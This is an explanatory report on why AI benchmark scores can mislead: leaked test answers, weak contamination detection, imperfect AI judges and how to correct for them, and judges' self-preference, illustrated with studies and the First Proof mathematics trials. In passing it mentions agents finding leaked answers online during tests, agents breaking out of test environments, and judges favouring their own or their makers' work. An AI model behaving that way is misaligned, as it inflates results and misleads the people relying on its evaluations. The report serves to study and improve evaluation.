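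Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes 11 flagged answers. With the leaks blocked, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, using several agents working together, still got 5 of 11 right, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

Some of the lost answers may have had nothing to do with the leaks, since agents' results vary between runs. If Opus 4.6 had an 87% chance on each of its 11 questions, it would get three or more wrong about 17% of the time. Sonnet's six losses are much harder to explain by chance, since their probability is about 0.6% at its 82.6% success rate. But the flagged questions may have been harder than average, because an agent that can't find an answer keeps searching and is more likely to come across a leaked one.

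A system that saw a leaked answer may not have relied on it, and a few leaked answers may hardly affect a score. Leaks still matter, because the systems failed to repeat 9 of 22 correct answers on reruns of these two sets of flagged questions. A rerun can test for reliance only when someone can block the leak. A memorised solution is hard to remove from a trained model, so a developer who says that its model would have solved the task anyway needs other evidence, such as the model's success on similar tasks it can't have seen.

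### Why a clean check proves little

Detection methods look for signs that a model has memorised a test. Some check whether it can complete a question from the opening words. Others measure whether it is unusually confident about the test, sometimes by comparison with another model. Each method can miss a leak that takes a different form.

A strict matching rule can miss contamination. HumanEval and HumanEval+ contain the same 164 programming questions, but their reference solutions can differ. When Qin and colleagues tested ERNIE, it wrote out more than 98% of the questions in each set in full. They counted a leak only if the model also reproduced the reference solution, so the measured leak was 96.3% on HumanEval but only 6.1% on HumanEval+. ERNIE's Anti-Hack score on HumanEval+ was still 79%, although it had evidently seen nearly all the questions. Qin and colleagues warn that even a measured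 leak of zero doesn't establish that the training data were clean.

Later training can also hide a leak. Wang and colleagues trained models on half the questions in each of six benchmarks, then tested whether ten detection methods could tell that half from the other. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen question from the training half above one from the unseen half. A perfect method scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%.

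On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best method initially averaged 89%, and a simpler one based on the model's confidence averaged 75%. The team then briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers on clean problems, and the averages fell to 80% and 61%. With more of this training, the simpler method was close to guessing.

The model kept its gain from the leak, averaging 45.6% after the reinforcement learning, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same kinds of training without the test questions. Wang and colleagues traced the loss of detectability mainly to clipping, a common technique that limits how far a single update can change the model. When they removed clipping, the simpler method's average fell by 2 points instead of 14.

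Detection was harder still when the leak came at the end of training. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model's score rose from 48.4% to 60.1% after training on half the questions, but none of the ten methods averaged above 63% in telling that half from the other. The model had become more confident about both halves. Wang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to reason about such problems rather than memorising particular answers. If so, part of the gain was a real improvement on that kind of question, which makes a leak harder to distinguish from tuning.

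Simple arithmetic shows how little a negative result can mean. Suppose that half of all models have trained on a benchmark, and that a check catches 60% of them and never accuses a clean model. The probability that a model that passes the check has trained on the benchmark is

(0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%.

If the check catches only 10%, the probability is 47%, hardly lower than before the check. A positive result can be much stronger evidence. A model is very unlikely to reproduce a long solution, including its original spelling mistake, unless it has seen that solution.

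### What private and new questions fix

If leaks are so hard to detect, evaluators may do better to prevent them. Angulo and colleagues sort leaks by the precautions that fail to stop them, and argue that keeping a test private blocks only one of five routes for leaks.

| What the system learned | Example | Does keeping the test private prevent it? | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test question, in any wording | A benchmark posted online | Yes | Keeping the questions private |
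| The material behind the question | A published fix for a software bug | No | Questions that require combining several sources |
| How something turned out | A forecasting question about an event that happened before training ended | No | Questions whose answers nobody knew when training ended |
| The pattern of the questions | A new word problem with a familiar structure | No | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details, then comparing scores |
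| The answer, during the test | A web page that lists the benchmark's answers | No | Blocking access and reading the transcripts |

A newly written question can still be contaminated if its answer was published before the model was trained. An expert might write a private set of genetics questions from old case reports, and a model trained on those reports could answer from memory. Questions about discoveries made after training ended avoid that problem, but the model may have seen similarly structured questions. Agents with internet access may also find the answers online. In extreme cases, agents have broken out of the test environment, which changing the questions cannot prevent.

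The company could have its agent reproduce papers that appeared after its model's training ended and whose code is not public. Someone would also have to read the transcripts. If the agent succeeded, copying would be a much less likely explanation, although the papers might still use methods that the model knows well.

Readers rarely get enough information to judge these precautions. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Of the 38 documents in the final analysis, only 5% fully described how the evaluators had dealt with test questions in the training data, and none covered all five routes. The coders often disagreed about how to classify a document, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Angulo and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a short form with each score. The form allows "unknown" as an answer, because outsiders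 often can't truthfully give any other when a model's training data are secret.

New questions can also be faulty. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where its probe had found fewer and less serious leaks. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported another audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80% must be passing some of the broken tasks, some of which have tests that accept incomplete fixes.

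## Errors made by the grader

A benchmark like SWE-Bench Pro can contain some tests that accept incomplete fixes and others that reject correct ones. These errors push a score in opposite directions, so a single accuracy figure for the grader doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low. Two measures used for medical diagnostic tests also apply to graders. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of failures that it rejects. A grader that passes every true success and a quarter of the failures has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 75%.

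To measure the two figures, the company would have experts mark a sample of attempts that its AI judge has also marked, and treat the experts' verdicts as correct.

### How often a pass is a true success

Suppose the company's agent truly reproduces 5% of papers as hard as the one it attempted, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed, and the judge passes 47.5 of them on average. The other 950 fail, and it passes 95 of those. So only one pass in three is a true success. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

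(0.05 × 0.95)/(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 33%.

The judge wrongly passes only a tenth of the failures, but there are nineteen failures for every success. The table gives the probability that a pass is a true success at different success rates and specificities, with sensitivity fixed at 95%.

| True success rate | Specificity 70% | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 49% |
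| 5% | 14% | 33% | 83% |
| 20% | 44% | 70% | 96% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | over 99% |

False passes therefore matter most for announcements of new abilities, which usually concern tasks that systems rarely complete. On those tasks, improving specificity also helps more than improving sensitivity. A pass multiplies the odds of a true success by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), which is 9.5 for this judge. Perfect sensitivity would raise that only to 10, while halving the rate of false passes would raise it to 19.

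An imperfect grader also weakens lower limits on the success rate that assume every pass is real. With a perfect grader, one pass in one attempt puts the success rate at 5% or more, at 95% confidence. With this judge, an agent that never succeeds still has a 10% chance of a pass, so one pass can't rule out a success rate of zero at that confidence level. As long as the judge's errors on the two attempts are unrelated, two passes in two attempts would put the rate at about 15% or more, compared with 22% or more for a perfect grader.

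Some benchmarks avoid most false passes by requiring formal proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave five AI systems 68 open mathematical problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and accepted only solutions written in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. A grader that wrongly passed 10% of incorrect solutions (90% specificity) would also have passed about seven of its 66 failures, so about seven of its nine apparent solutions would have been false.

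AI graders have improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well models find errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models caught around 30% of the errors, while the best model in July 2026 caught 99% in papers with a single error. A checker could catch every error by objecting to every paper, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also measured how many objections were valid, though with an older model.

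### Correcting a benchmark score

An evaluator can correct the average score on a benchmark without finding out which passes were false. If θ is the true success rate, the grader's passes come from successes it recognised and failures it missed:

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

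Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from screening test results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges.

Suppose the company's judge passes 80% of attempts on an easier benchmark. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, the corrected rate is 0.70/0.85, or 82%. If the specificity is only 70%, the corrected rate is 0.50/0.65, or 77%.

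The first correction raises the score because most attempts succeed. The judge then has many more chances to reject a success than to pass a failure, so wrong rejections can outnumber false passes even if the judge rarely rejects a success. For the first judge, the two errors balance at a true success rate of 67%. Its scores are too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. For the second judge, the errors balance at 86%, so its score of 80% was too high.

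The correction matters more on hard benchmarks. With the first judge, an agent with a true success rate of 5% would score 14%, and one that never succeeded would score 10%. With the second judge, an agent that never succeeded should score about 30%. If an agent scored 20%, the formula would give a negative success rate. Chance could explain a score slightly below 30%, but a score far below it means that the judge's error rates on these attempts differ from the ones the evaluator measured.

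### Uncertainty about the grader

The company knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity only from the sample that its experts marked. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the standard error of the corrected rate:

SE² = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/J².

Here r is the observed rate over n attempts, q₁ is the sensitivity, measured on m₁ true successes, and q₀ is the specificity, measured on m₀ failures. J is Youden's index, q₁ + q₀ − 1. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often.

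Suppose the first judge's 80% comes from 1,000 attempts, and experts marked 100 successes and 100 failures to measure the judge's error rates. The corrected rate of 82% then has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 77% to 88%. The published method also adjusts for small samples, which moves this interval up by about a point. The usual formula, which treats the judge's verdicts as correct, gives a standard error of only 1.3 points.

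Running the agent a million more times would reduce the standard error only from 2.7 points to 2.2, because the rest comes from uncertainty about the judge. Most of that uncertainty is about the judge's sensitivity, since most attempts succeed. The experts would do better to mark about 150 successes and 50 failures, which would reduce the standard error to 2.4 points. For an agent that usually fails, they should mostly mark failures. Lee and colleagues suggest marking about ten of each first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

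In simulated evaluations with 1,000 test answers, 200 expert-marked answers, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the corrected intervals contained the true success rate close to 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except near the rate where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out.

If experts have to mark attempts anyway, the company could drop the judge and report the share that the experts passed. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity improves the estimate only if both are above about 85%. Below that, the experts' marks alone give a more precise answer, even if the judge can mark unlimited attempts. At 90%, the judge helps only if the true success rate is between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, between 6% and 94%. Correcting the judge's score is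 therefore least useful when successes are rare, which is also when false passes distort that score most.

AI judges are sometimes accurate enough to do better than human marks alone. None of seven judges reached that accuracy on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### A grader measured on one model and used on another

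The correction still works if the agent succeeds more often on the test than in the expert-marked sample, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Measuring these rates once and reusing them for every new model saves money but can make a score far less accurate than leaving it uncorrected, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows.

Fiedler compared two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. An AI judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. Since the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler could compare every estimate with the model's true score. These are the results for biology, with Mistral Large as the judge.

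| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Judge's uncorrected score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| PPI++, with separate human marks for each model | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

The judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its specificity was poor for both, at 39.5% for Qwen and 34.8% for Gemma. Applying Qwen's figures to Gemma's observed score gives

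(0.699 + 0.395 − 1)/(0.988 + 0.395 − 1) = 0.094/0.383 ≈ 25%.

A score went from 7 points too low to about 52 points too low. The 95% interval for the difference between the models was −49 to −19 points, so a reader would have been confident that the worse model was better. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the same method estimated the difference at −22 points.

Fiedler derives a formula for the error that comes from borrowing another model's figures:

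[θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)]/J.

The changes are measured from the model that supplied the figures to the model under test, and J is the first model's value. The formula gives −46 points for Gemma's biology score, which is most of the error. Dividing by J magnifies the error from the mismatch. An error of one point in the numerator becomes 1.2 points with a J of 0.85 and 2.6 points with Qwen's J of 0.38.

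These judges were weak, and part of the mismatch may have come from the design. Fiedler told the judge to pass only accurate and sufficient reasoning, but counted a success whenever the chosen option was right. If Gemma often picked the right option after thin or faulty reasoning, a judge that followed its instructions could appear to have low sensitivity. Corrections can also go wrong with better judges. Suppose the company measured its judge's specificity at 90% on an old agent, but the new agent's failures are more convincing and the judge's specificity is now 70%. The company would correct an observed success rate of 80% to 82%, when the true rate is 77%.

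Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning. A small difference doesn't make borrowing safe. In mathematics, the two models were only 0.3 points apart and their values of J did not differ significantly, but the borrowed correction still put Gemma 9 points behind with one judge and 6 with the other.

The alternative in the table's last row, PPI++, is a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts with the score that humans gave a sample of the model's own answers, then adjusts it using the judge's scores on a larger set. If the judge is poor, PPI++ gives the judge's scores little weight. In biology, it put the right model ahead but estimated a gap about three times too large. It also needs new human scores for every model.

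Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference can fail when the human-marked sample has a different success rate from the test, for example because its questions were easier. In their simulations of that case, it was biased and the Rogan–Gladen correction was not. The best choice depends on whether it is more believable that the sample is representative of the test or that the judge's error rates have stayed the same. A company testing one model on new questions may have reason to trust the judge's old error rates, but a company comparing different models should have people mark some of each model's answers.

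Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel in a comparison of two versions of one model if the errors stay the same. In a pass-or-fail test they cancel only partly, because the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by J. A real improvement of 5 points would appear as 4.3 points with a J of 0.85, and as 1.9 points with a J of 0.38. The direction would be right, but a weak judge could make a useful improvement too small to detect.

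### Certifying a low failure rate

A customer may want assurance that an agent fails on fewer than 5% of routine tasks, without needing to know the exact rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for this that uses an imperfect judge. The default assumption is that the system fails too often unless the evidence shows otherwise, and the test aims to keep the risk of certifying a bad system to at most 5%.

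With the judge from the first example, a system that failed exactly 5% of the time would have

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25%

of its attempts rejected. To be certified, a system must have a rejection rate below this by a margin that allows for chance, both in the judge's verdicts and in the measurement of its error rates. Suppose the judge marks 10,000 attempts and experts mark 200, of which 10 are failures. The margin then lowers the threshold to 6.6%.

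The judge would reject 5% of even a flawless system's work, which leaves little room for real failures. A system has a better-than-even chance of certification only if its true failure rate is below about 2%. If the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, that threshold would be 4.4%. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap", and the main way to shrink it is to have experts mark more attempts.

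For a tolerance of 1%, the same numbers give a threshold of 3.2%, and a flawless system would usually fail the test. It would need more than 2,000 expert-marked attempts to have an even chance of passing. Without the judge, experts could certify the same system after marking 299 attempts and finding no failures.

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge is worth using, and it becomes harder to meet as failures become rarer. Their main simulation used a tolerance of 25%, far looser than most customers would accept from a product. This judge meets the condition at that tolerance with a true failure rate of 15%, but at a tolerance of 5% and a true rate of 2%, it is better to use the experts alone.

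In experiments with toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method kept wrongful certifications at about the intended 5%. The mathematical guarantee is slightly weaker because it includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare, and suggest using exact Clopper–Pearson limits then.

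### When the answer key is wrong

All these methods assume that somebody knows the right answers. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, and Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% were faulty, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the problems, the figure rose to 42%, and the June revision was based on that figure.

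Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) confirms that figure and breaks it down by difficulty.

| | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest problems) | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

A grader with a wrong answer key marks correct answers as incorrect. If every faulty problem had caused this error, the highest possible honest score on the old version of the benchmark would have been 58%. The actual limit was probably higher, since a system can sometimes pass a problem despite an ambiguity or other fault. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that the best model on the new version, Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3.

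Some of GPT-5's failures on the ten problems that Epoch had it retry 100 times each may also have been correct answers that the answer key rejected, just as faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct fixes. About four in ten problems were faulty before the revision, and the share was probably higher among those that GPT-5 had never solved.

A much smaller rate of grading errors can matter when models answer nearly every question correctly. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. They found that the answer key was wrong for 63 questions, or 1.2%. A model that actually gets 2% of questions wrong could therefore appear to get about 3% wrong,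 and more than a third of its recorded mistakes would come from errors in the key.

Epoch now also reviews the quality of other organisations' benchmarks, in a programme that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. An easy way to find questions worth checking is to look for those where models disagree with the answer key. In Yue and Vance's study, the models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the disputed cases. But this method misses questions where the models and the key give the same wrong answer.

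## Graders that are not independent of the system

The company's AI judge can make the same mistakes as the agent it grades, because both come from the same developer and probably learned from much of the same data. If the agent gets a method in the paper wrong, the judge may get it wrong in the same way and pass the attempt.

Grading is independent when, given whether an attempt truly succeeded, the grader's error tells us nothing about the system's error. As a formula,

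P(pass | T, E) = P(pass | T),

where T records whether the attempt truly succeeded, E describes what the system got wrong, and the bar means "given". Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10% of failures. If it is independent, it passes 10% of the failures that come from a coding slip, 10% of those that come from a misread formula, and 10% of the failures of every system, including its own relatives. No real grader meets this condition exactly, because subtle errors fool everyone more often than crude ones. But the further a grader is from meeting it, the less its average error rate applies to any particular system.

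Two highly accurate graders agree on almost every attempt because both are usually right, so agreement alone doesn't prove that they are dependent. To detect dependence, an evaluator has to look at successful and failed attempts separately and check whether the graders make mistakes on the same ones.

### The cost of shared errors

Suppose the company adds a second judge, and each judge wrongly passes a share q of failures. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, both judges pass the same failure with probability

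q² + ρq(1 − q).

If two judges each wrongly pass 10% of failed attempts and their errors are independent, both wrongly pass the same attempt 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. When the first judge wrongly passes an attempt, an independent second judge catches the mistake 90% of the time, but a correlated one catches it only 45% of the time.

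The difference between independent and correlated judges is large on hard tasks. When the agent truly reproduces only 5% of papers, an attempt that the earlier judge passes has a 33% chance of being a true success. If two independent judges pass it, the chance rises to 83%. If the judges' errors correlate at 0.5 on successes as well as failures, two passes raise it only to 47%. Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help much. The average verdict of ten such judges varies as much as that of 1.8 independent judges, and adding more can never reduce the variance below that of two independent judges.

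A single judge can also share errors with the agent. Suppose that 40% of the agent's failures come from misconceptions that the judge shares, and that the judge passes all of those and 10% of the rest. It then passes

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 46%

of the agent's failures, and the chance that a pass is a true success drops from 33% to 10%.

### Three ways to lose independence

A judge can share a model's blind spots without knowing whose work it is marking. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* offers an explanation. A model that marks an answer in effect answers the question again and compares the results. Two copies of one model tend to give the same answer, right or wrong, so they tend to mark each other's answers correct.

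The blind spots can also affect the measurement of the judge's accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used agents and judges from a single model family. It checked the judges on 54 sets of code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that this design cannot distinguish the faults of AI judges in general from those of one model family.

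A judge may also grade its own output more leniently than equally good work by others. It might do so because it recognises the work, finds the wording familiar, or has been told who wrote it.

The third problem is that a developer grading its own system has an interest in the result. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Validating Claims About AI* that claims based on benchmark scores increasingly influence regulation, investment and decisions about where to use a model. A developer that wants a good score can get one without cheating, by submitting the most promising attempt, counting a borderline proof as correct, or stopping checking once the answer looks right. A fixed answer key leaves less room for such decisions, which may be partly why Epoch AI found only small differences when it reran developers' published tests.

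Models can favour their makers too. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, an audit of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, found that the models ranked their own company's products 0.2 places higher than benchmark results justified. The effect is small, and recommending products is a different task from grading.

### Bias or better answers?

A model that often prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. A fair judge would also prefer a strong model's answers to a weak one's.

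Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to separate a model's bias toward its own answers from the quality of those answers by subtracting a reference verdict. Each model compared its own answers with another model's, and three other models voted on the same pairs. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%, which makes Qwen look biased, but the three reference judges gave them 54.5%, so Qwen had, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers.

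The smallest models seemed much more biased. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave its own answers a win rate 41.7 percentage points above the reference, while the gap for a 14-billion-parameter version was 2.1 points. But a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones could get the same result as one that favors its own. If a small model's answers deserve to win 8% of comparisons and it chooses at random, it will pick its own 50% of the time and appear to have a bias of 42 points. The reference judges were also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

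Tasks with known answers give a cleaner test of self-preference. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each model judged every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The key comparisons had exactly one correct answer.

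On the mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in such a pair, it was correct 97% of the time. So the developer's reply is largely right for a strong model. But when Qwen's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time.

The two figures are compatible because Qwen's answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is correct in 960 of 1,000 such pairs, and it nearly always chooses that answer. In the other 40, it wrongly chooses its own answer about 34 times, which is only 3% or 4% of all the times it chooses its own answer.

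On tasks that the model usually fails, the 86% matters much more than the 97%. If the model succeeded 5% of the time, and a grader passed every success and 86% of failures, a pass would raise the probability of success only from 5% to 6%. The comparison isn't exact, because choosing between two answers differs from passing or failing one. Still, a model's approval of its own work may give almost no evidence of success on the tasks where a pass would be most impressive.

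The 86% also may not reflect a preference for the model's own answers. A model that made an error when solving a problem may repeat it when judging, and would then prefer any answer containing that error, whoever wrote it. Showing it the same wrong answer from another model would help separate the two explanations. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges made this mistake less often when they reasoned at length before deciding, which suggests that some of these mistakes come from judging too hastily.

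Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of equal quality. Two reference models gave 20 models' answers to 100 questions scores out of ten, and answers whose scores were within a quarter of a point counted as equal. More capable models were no fairer when judging their own answers, and some were more biased. Asking judges to compare answers on one dimension at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

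However, the label "equal" was imprecise, because the two reference models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the permitted gap. When two noisy scores match, the stronger model's answer is still more likely to be the better one. Some of strong models' apparent bias could therefore be good judgement.

### Telling the judge who the author is

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten recent models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, repeating the task 30 times. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one.

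Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 gave its own an extra 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also ranked Kimi's selections near the top. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points, or 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. They also cite Roytburg and others, who attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer is better.

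In a second experiment, the judges rated selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 points and the others about 4.5, and who had actually chosen them made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

The false labels rule out the explanation that the judges' own work was better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in eight models across 72 experiments. The models associated good qualities with their own names, companies and chief executives, and when the experimenters gave a model a false identity, its preference followed that identity. Most of those experiments tested attitudes, though, while Chae and colleagues measured the scores that judges gave to work.

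Deleting the author's name is easy, so evaluators have little excuse for leaving it in. This may not be enough for ordinary text, because style can still reveal which model wrote it or make it seem familiar to the grader. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' answers in one style, the measured bias of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. The problem is harder to avoid when an agent reviews its work in the same conversation, because the conversation shows who did the work. Models tend to be most lenient towards actions they have just generated.

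Grading a related model's output may be less of a problem than grading one's own. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. But stories have no correct answer, so this result doesn't show whether related models miss the same mistakes.

### The Stanford retest

Much of the 2025 evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, November 2, 2026) reported how 50 widely cited findings about language models had held up. The two Stanford researchers repeated each test on 20 models, released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to the size of each effect.

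| Verdict by September 2026 | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired (a fifth of the original effect or less) | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, inventing references |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Judges' preference for longer answers |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Judges' preference for their own answers |

The other two findings that had strengthened were that models tailor their praise to the user's preferences and that they pick random numbers poorly. Developers have fixed many failures of ability, but newer models favour their own answers more than the models in the original study did.

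The retest is good evidence that the problem persists, but weaker evidence that bias has grown. Queen and Zou kept the original setups, and a setup that doesn't separate bias from quality will show a larger effect as the judges' own answers improve. The findings of Chae and colleagues, whose judges included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also suggest caution about concluding that bias has grown. Both results could be true, since blind judges may show little preference for their own work on a task without prose and a strong preference for it on ordinary answers.

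### OpenAI grades its own proofs

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not published. In February 2026 the organisers released ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them. They set no rules about human help and didn't grade the entries. Scientific American reports that in the organisers' own trials, AI systems wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed.

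OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on February 14 and initially thought that its solutions to problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were probably correct. Six days later, after the organisers had published their commentary and other mathematicians had read the proofs, it withdrew its claim about problem 2. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives the other five "a high chance of being correct" and describes several more as still under review.

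The same account describes how OpenAI produced and checked the proofs. The model was still in training. It solved problems 9 and 10 first, and the researcher running it judged that it solved at least three more as training continued. Staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify them. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, partly for verification. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

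This process allowed all three kinds of dependence. ChatGPT was checking the work of a closely related model, and may have shared its errors and favoured its style. The people who chose the attempts and decided how many to call correct worked for OpenAI, which stood to benefit. The company acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like" for a controlled evaluation.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI was dishonest. It published the proofs, which let outsiders find the mistake, and corrected its count within a week. Six claims are too few to measure how reliable its judgement was. Even if the other five proofs are correct, one error in six is compatible with a long-run error rate anywhere from below 1% to 64%. No one can tell which kind of dependence let the error through, or whether independent graders working at the same speed would have caught it.

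Scientific American notes that companies' internal efforts vastly outperformed their public models in the February round. Better models, human suggestions, extra attempts and lenient grading could each explain part of that gap, but readers had no way to tell how much each contributed.

### The second batch

The next round changed who ran the systems and who graded them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten new problems between May 28 and June 1. The scores are out of date as a measure of mathematical ability, since a mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis less than six months later, but the grading is still among the most careful available.

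The people who contributed problems agreed not to work for AI companies during the project and wrote down in advance how difficult and original they thought their solutions were. The organisers ran every system themselves, giving each one all ten problems, 24 hours, and no further instructions. This ruled out choosing the best of several runs and made undisclosed human help very unlikely.

The organisers then gave the proofs random animal names and sent each one to two or three of 30 specialist referees. Referees could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Verdicts of "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" counted as passes. Referees treated an error as minor if they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

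| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and others) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because server errors stopped it from submitting a proof for problem 6. The organisers thought it would plausibly have passed that problem, but left its score at six.

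The best score of six depends on counting proofs that needed minor revisions. It would be two if only flawless proofs counted, and seven if major revisions were acceptable. Six is the most sensible of the three for a claim about mathematics, because most of the minor revisions concerned missing citations or poor explanations, and the organisers had told referees not to mark a correct and comprehensible proof lower for those faults. But Scientific American reports that borderline answers left some doubt about the final scores.

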